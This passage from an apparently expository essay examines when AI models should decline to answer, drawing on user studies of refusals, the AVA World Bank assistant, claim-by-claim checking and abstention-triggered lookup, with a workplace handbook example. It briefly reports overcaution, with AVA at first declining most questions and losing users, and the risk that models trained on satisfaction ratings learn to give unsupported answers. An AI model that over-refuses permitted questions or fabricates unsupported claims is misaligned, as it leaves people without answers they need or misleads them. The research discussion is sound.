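Even when a system is right to decline, the employee still has no answer. She might call the personnel office, search the handbook herself, guess, or ask a general chatbot that will give her a number. The benefit of declining depends heavily on which she does. In the earlier batch of 100 questions, a perfect check scored 42 when each error lost three points. If users asked a chatbot half of the 30 declined questions and acted on its answers, and it was right 10% of the time, the score would drop to 3.

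Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, measured how people feel about refusals. They showed 599 American adults 18 general-knowledge questions with stored AI responses. Depending on the group, the system refused none, two or four of the questions, and half of its other answers were false. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. False answers fell in between, even though participants rated them as less accurate than the correct ones. If developers train a model on ratings like these, it may learn to give doubtful answers instead of refusing.

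When refusals were rare, satisfaction with a refusal rose from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale if the system briefly explained that it had found too little information or conflicting information. With four refusals, it rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. A few refusals made little difference to participants' overall ratings of the system, but people with a strong need for definite answers rated the systems that refused lower.

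Participants also rated the refusing system's remaining answers as no more accurate than those of the system that never refused. They were right, because half of the answers given were false in every group. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would come to trust an assistant whose refusals removed its errors. Wrong answers also had no consequences in the experiment, and it did not measure what people did after a refusal.

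Users were more receptive to declining in a study of people at work. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) followed more than 2,200 people in 116 countries who could use AVA, an assistant that answers from World Bank reports. When the reports don't support an answer, AVA declines, briefly explains why and suggests how to rephrase the question. Most of the 20 users interviewed preferred this to speculation. One called "I don't know" half of the answer, because it pointed to a gap in the research. Another kept rewording the question until AVA produced something.

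Others disliked it. One user found a bare "I don't know" rude, and another warned that if AVA kept declining, "I'm just going to go and use Google." At first, when the library held only about 50 reports, AVA declined 40% to 70% of questions, and some users switched to other tools. The team then used the unanswered questions to decide what to add. Once the library held more than 4,000 reports, AVA declined about 10% of questions under the same standard of evidence.

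Many of those early abstentions were probably correct, since the reports weren't there, but they didn't help the people asking. An employer can log the questions its assistant declines to see which rules are missing. If 20 people ask about part-time leave, the personnel office should write a rule on it.

The evidence on long-term use is limited. About 73% of AVA's users never came back for a second session, and the study doesn't show how many left because AVA declined to answer. Some of the researchers work for the World Bank or for a company involved in AVA, and people who agree to an interview may like a tool more than those who abandoned it. The interviews also record what users remember doing, not how often they then found a correct answer.

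### Answering part of a question

In a long answer, an assistant can answer the part of a question its documents support, cite the source, say what is missing, and offer to refer the rest to someone who can settle it. For example, if an employee asks how much leave full-time and part-time staff get, the assistant could reply: "Full-time employees get 16 weeks after a year of service (handbook, page 12). I searched for 'part-time' and 'reduced hours' and found no rule for part-time staff. Would you like me to send your question to the personnel office?" If the employee had asked only about "leave", the assistant could first ask which kind she meant.

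*CLAIR-Fin* (2026), a system for questions about a central bank's annual report, builds its answers one claim at a time. It adds a line with a citation for each claim that passes its check, and a sentence saying that the evidence is insufficient for each claim that fails. A language model then smooths the lines into prose, with instructions to add nothing. If the model drops a citation, the system uses the unpolished lines instead. The system abstains completely only if every claim fails.

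When the material supports only part of an answer, a model can fill in the rest without support. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* includes a question about whether a visa applicant must pay the British health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free and whether family members are covered. In one version, the material answers the first and third parts but not the second. It doesn't establish that healthcare is free for the whole family, though that is easy to infer from the other two answers. Without an instruction to stay within the material, both models in the test also added unsupported claims to about a quarter of the parts they could answer.

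Checking claim by claim can also remove much of an answer. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes a trial on answers of three to five sentences, with a target of at most 30% false claims among those kept. The method met the target but kept only 32% of the claims, and some of those were still false. A better confidence score would let the system keep more.

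Some models can learn to give more informative refusals. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained to decline unanswerable questions and then explain what was missing or wrong. The model matched or beat much larger general-purpose models at this, which suggests that size alone isn't enough to make a model's refusals helpful.

### Removing doubtful claims or marking them

A system that finds a doubtful claim can leave it out or show it with a warning. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025), a study presented at the AI ethics conference AIES, compared these options by testing them on 148 IBM employees. Each participant read four AI-written biographies of little-known people, in which 43% of the facts were wrong on average. Participants then judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could check the person's Wikipedia page.

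| How the biography handled doubtful facts | Trust (out of 5) | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Left them unmarked | 3.22 | 78% |
| Highlighted them in orange | 3.23 | 66% |
| Highlighted the reliable facts in blue | 3.31 | 78% |
| Replaced them with "[..]" | 3.87 | 86% |
| Made them vaguer | 3.87 | 90% |

The vaguer versions turned a move "to Paris in 1950", for example, into a move to another country in the 1950s. Readers trusted the biographies more when doubtful facts were removed or made vaguer than in any of the three other formats. They also made more correct judgments than when the doubtful facts were highlighted, although the differences from the unmarked version could be due to chance. Readers did not rate the shortened biographies as clearly less complete, and no format made them clearly more likely to open the Wikipedia page.

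Those texts deserved the higher trust because they contained no known errors. People had labeled every fact in advance, and the researchers corrected the vaguer versions by hand. A real checker would sometimes delete true facts, and readers who don't know the subject would be unlikely to notice. Do and Geyer acknowledge both limits and warn against applying their results to high-stakes decisions.

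Silently removing sentences would be a poor choice for the handbook. If the assistant drafts a sentence about full-time staff and one about part-time staff, and a checker deletes the second, the part-time employee reads only that full-time staff get 16 weeks and may conclude that she gets nothing. With the mark "[..]", she would know that something was removed, but not what. A vaguer claim is useful only if the handbook supports it, as the passages supported "pneumonia" in Rayeed and colleagues' drug questions.

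### Using an abstention to trigger a search

An abstention can also tell the system where to look harder. Researchers at Microsoft and the Indian Institute of Technology Jammu tried this on medical exam questions. The method that Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, describe has four steps:

1. The model reasons about the question and all its options without choosing one.
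2. It judges each option separately against that reasoning, as true, false or unknown.
3. For any option it marks unknown, the system looks up definitions and synonyms in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical terms.
4. The model judges all the options again, with the new material added for the uncertain ones.

The share of questions answered correctly rose from 82.9% to 92.5%. On single options from the MedReason collection, GPT-5.5 improved from 92.0% to 96.2% and DeepSeek-R1 from 91.1% to 93.4%, and both models almost stopped abstaining. The gains were smaller on MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams, where the models had abstained less to begin with.

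Part of the improvement comes from the scoring, which counts "unknown" as an error, so replacing it with an answer can only raise the score. The method does nothing when the model is confidently wrong, because the lookup starts only if the model marks an option as unknown. A handbook assistant could use the same idea to look up "part-time" in the company's glossary, find that older documents call these employees "reduced-hours staff", and search again. It would not start the lookup if it were already confident in the answer "eight weeks".

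### When the document is wrong

If the company has raised parental leave to 18 weeks but the handbook still lists 16, the assistant's answer of 16 weeks is supported but false. No rule for abstaining catches this error, because no evidence is missing. A claim checker would find the answer fully supported, and repeated answers would agree. Setiawan's altered passages misled models in a similar way, but here the company simply failed to update its handbook.

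Tests of abstention usually assume that their reference material is correct. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* treats its material as authoritative, though its author wrote the visa rules from his own understanding and does not guarantee that they are current. A model that repeats an outdated rule from it gets full marks.

Citations can make such an error more convincing. Someone who opens the page cited for an outdated figure will find the figure there and feel reassured. AVA's users valued its page-level citations highly, and several trusted its answers because they came from the World Bank. One told Karnatak and colleagues that everybody knows the Bank's name and that "all the information is correct". Users mostly checked claims that surprised them.

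Adding documents so that a system declines less often can increase this risk. A system can answer more questions from a library of 4,000 reports than from one of 50, but somebody has to keep far more pages current. An employer could get its assistant to answer more questions by loading old memos and earlier editions of the handbook, but some of those answers would be years out of date.

Fixing this is mostly up to the people who maintain the documents. Each document needs an owner who updates it and withdraws versions that no longer apply. The assistant can help by including the revision date in its reply: "16 weeks, according to the handbook last revised in March 2024." An employee who has heard that the rules changed then has a reason to call the personnel office.
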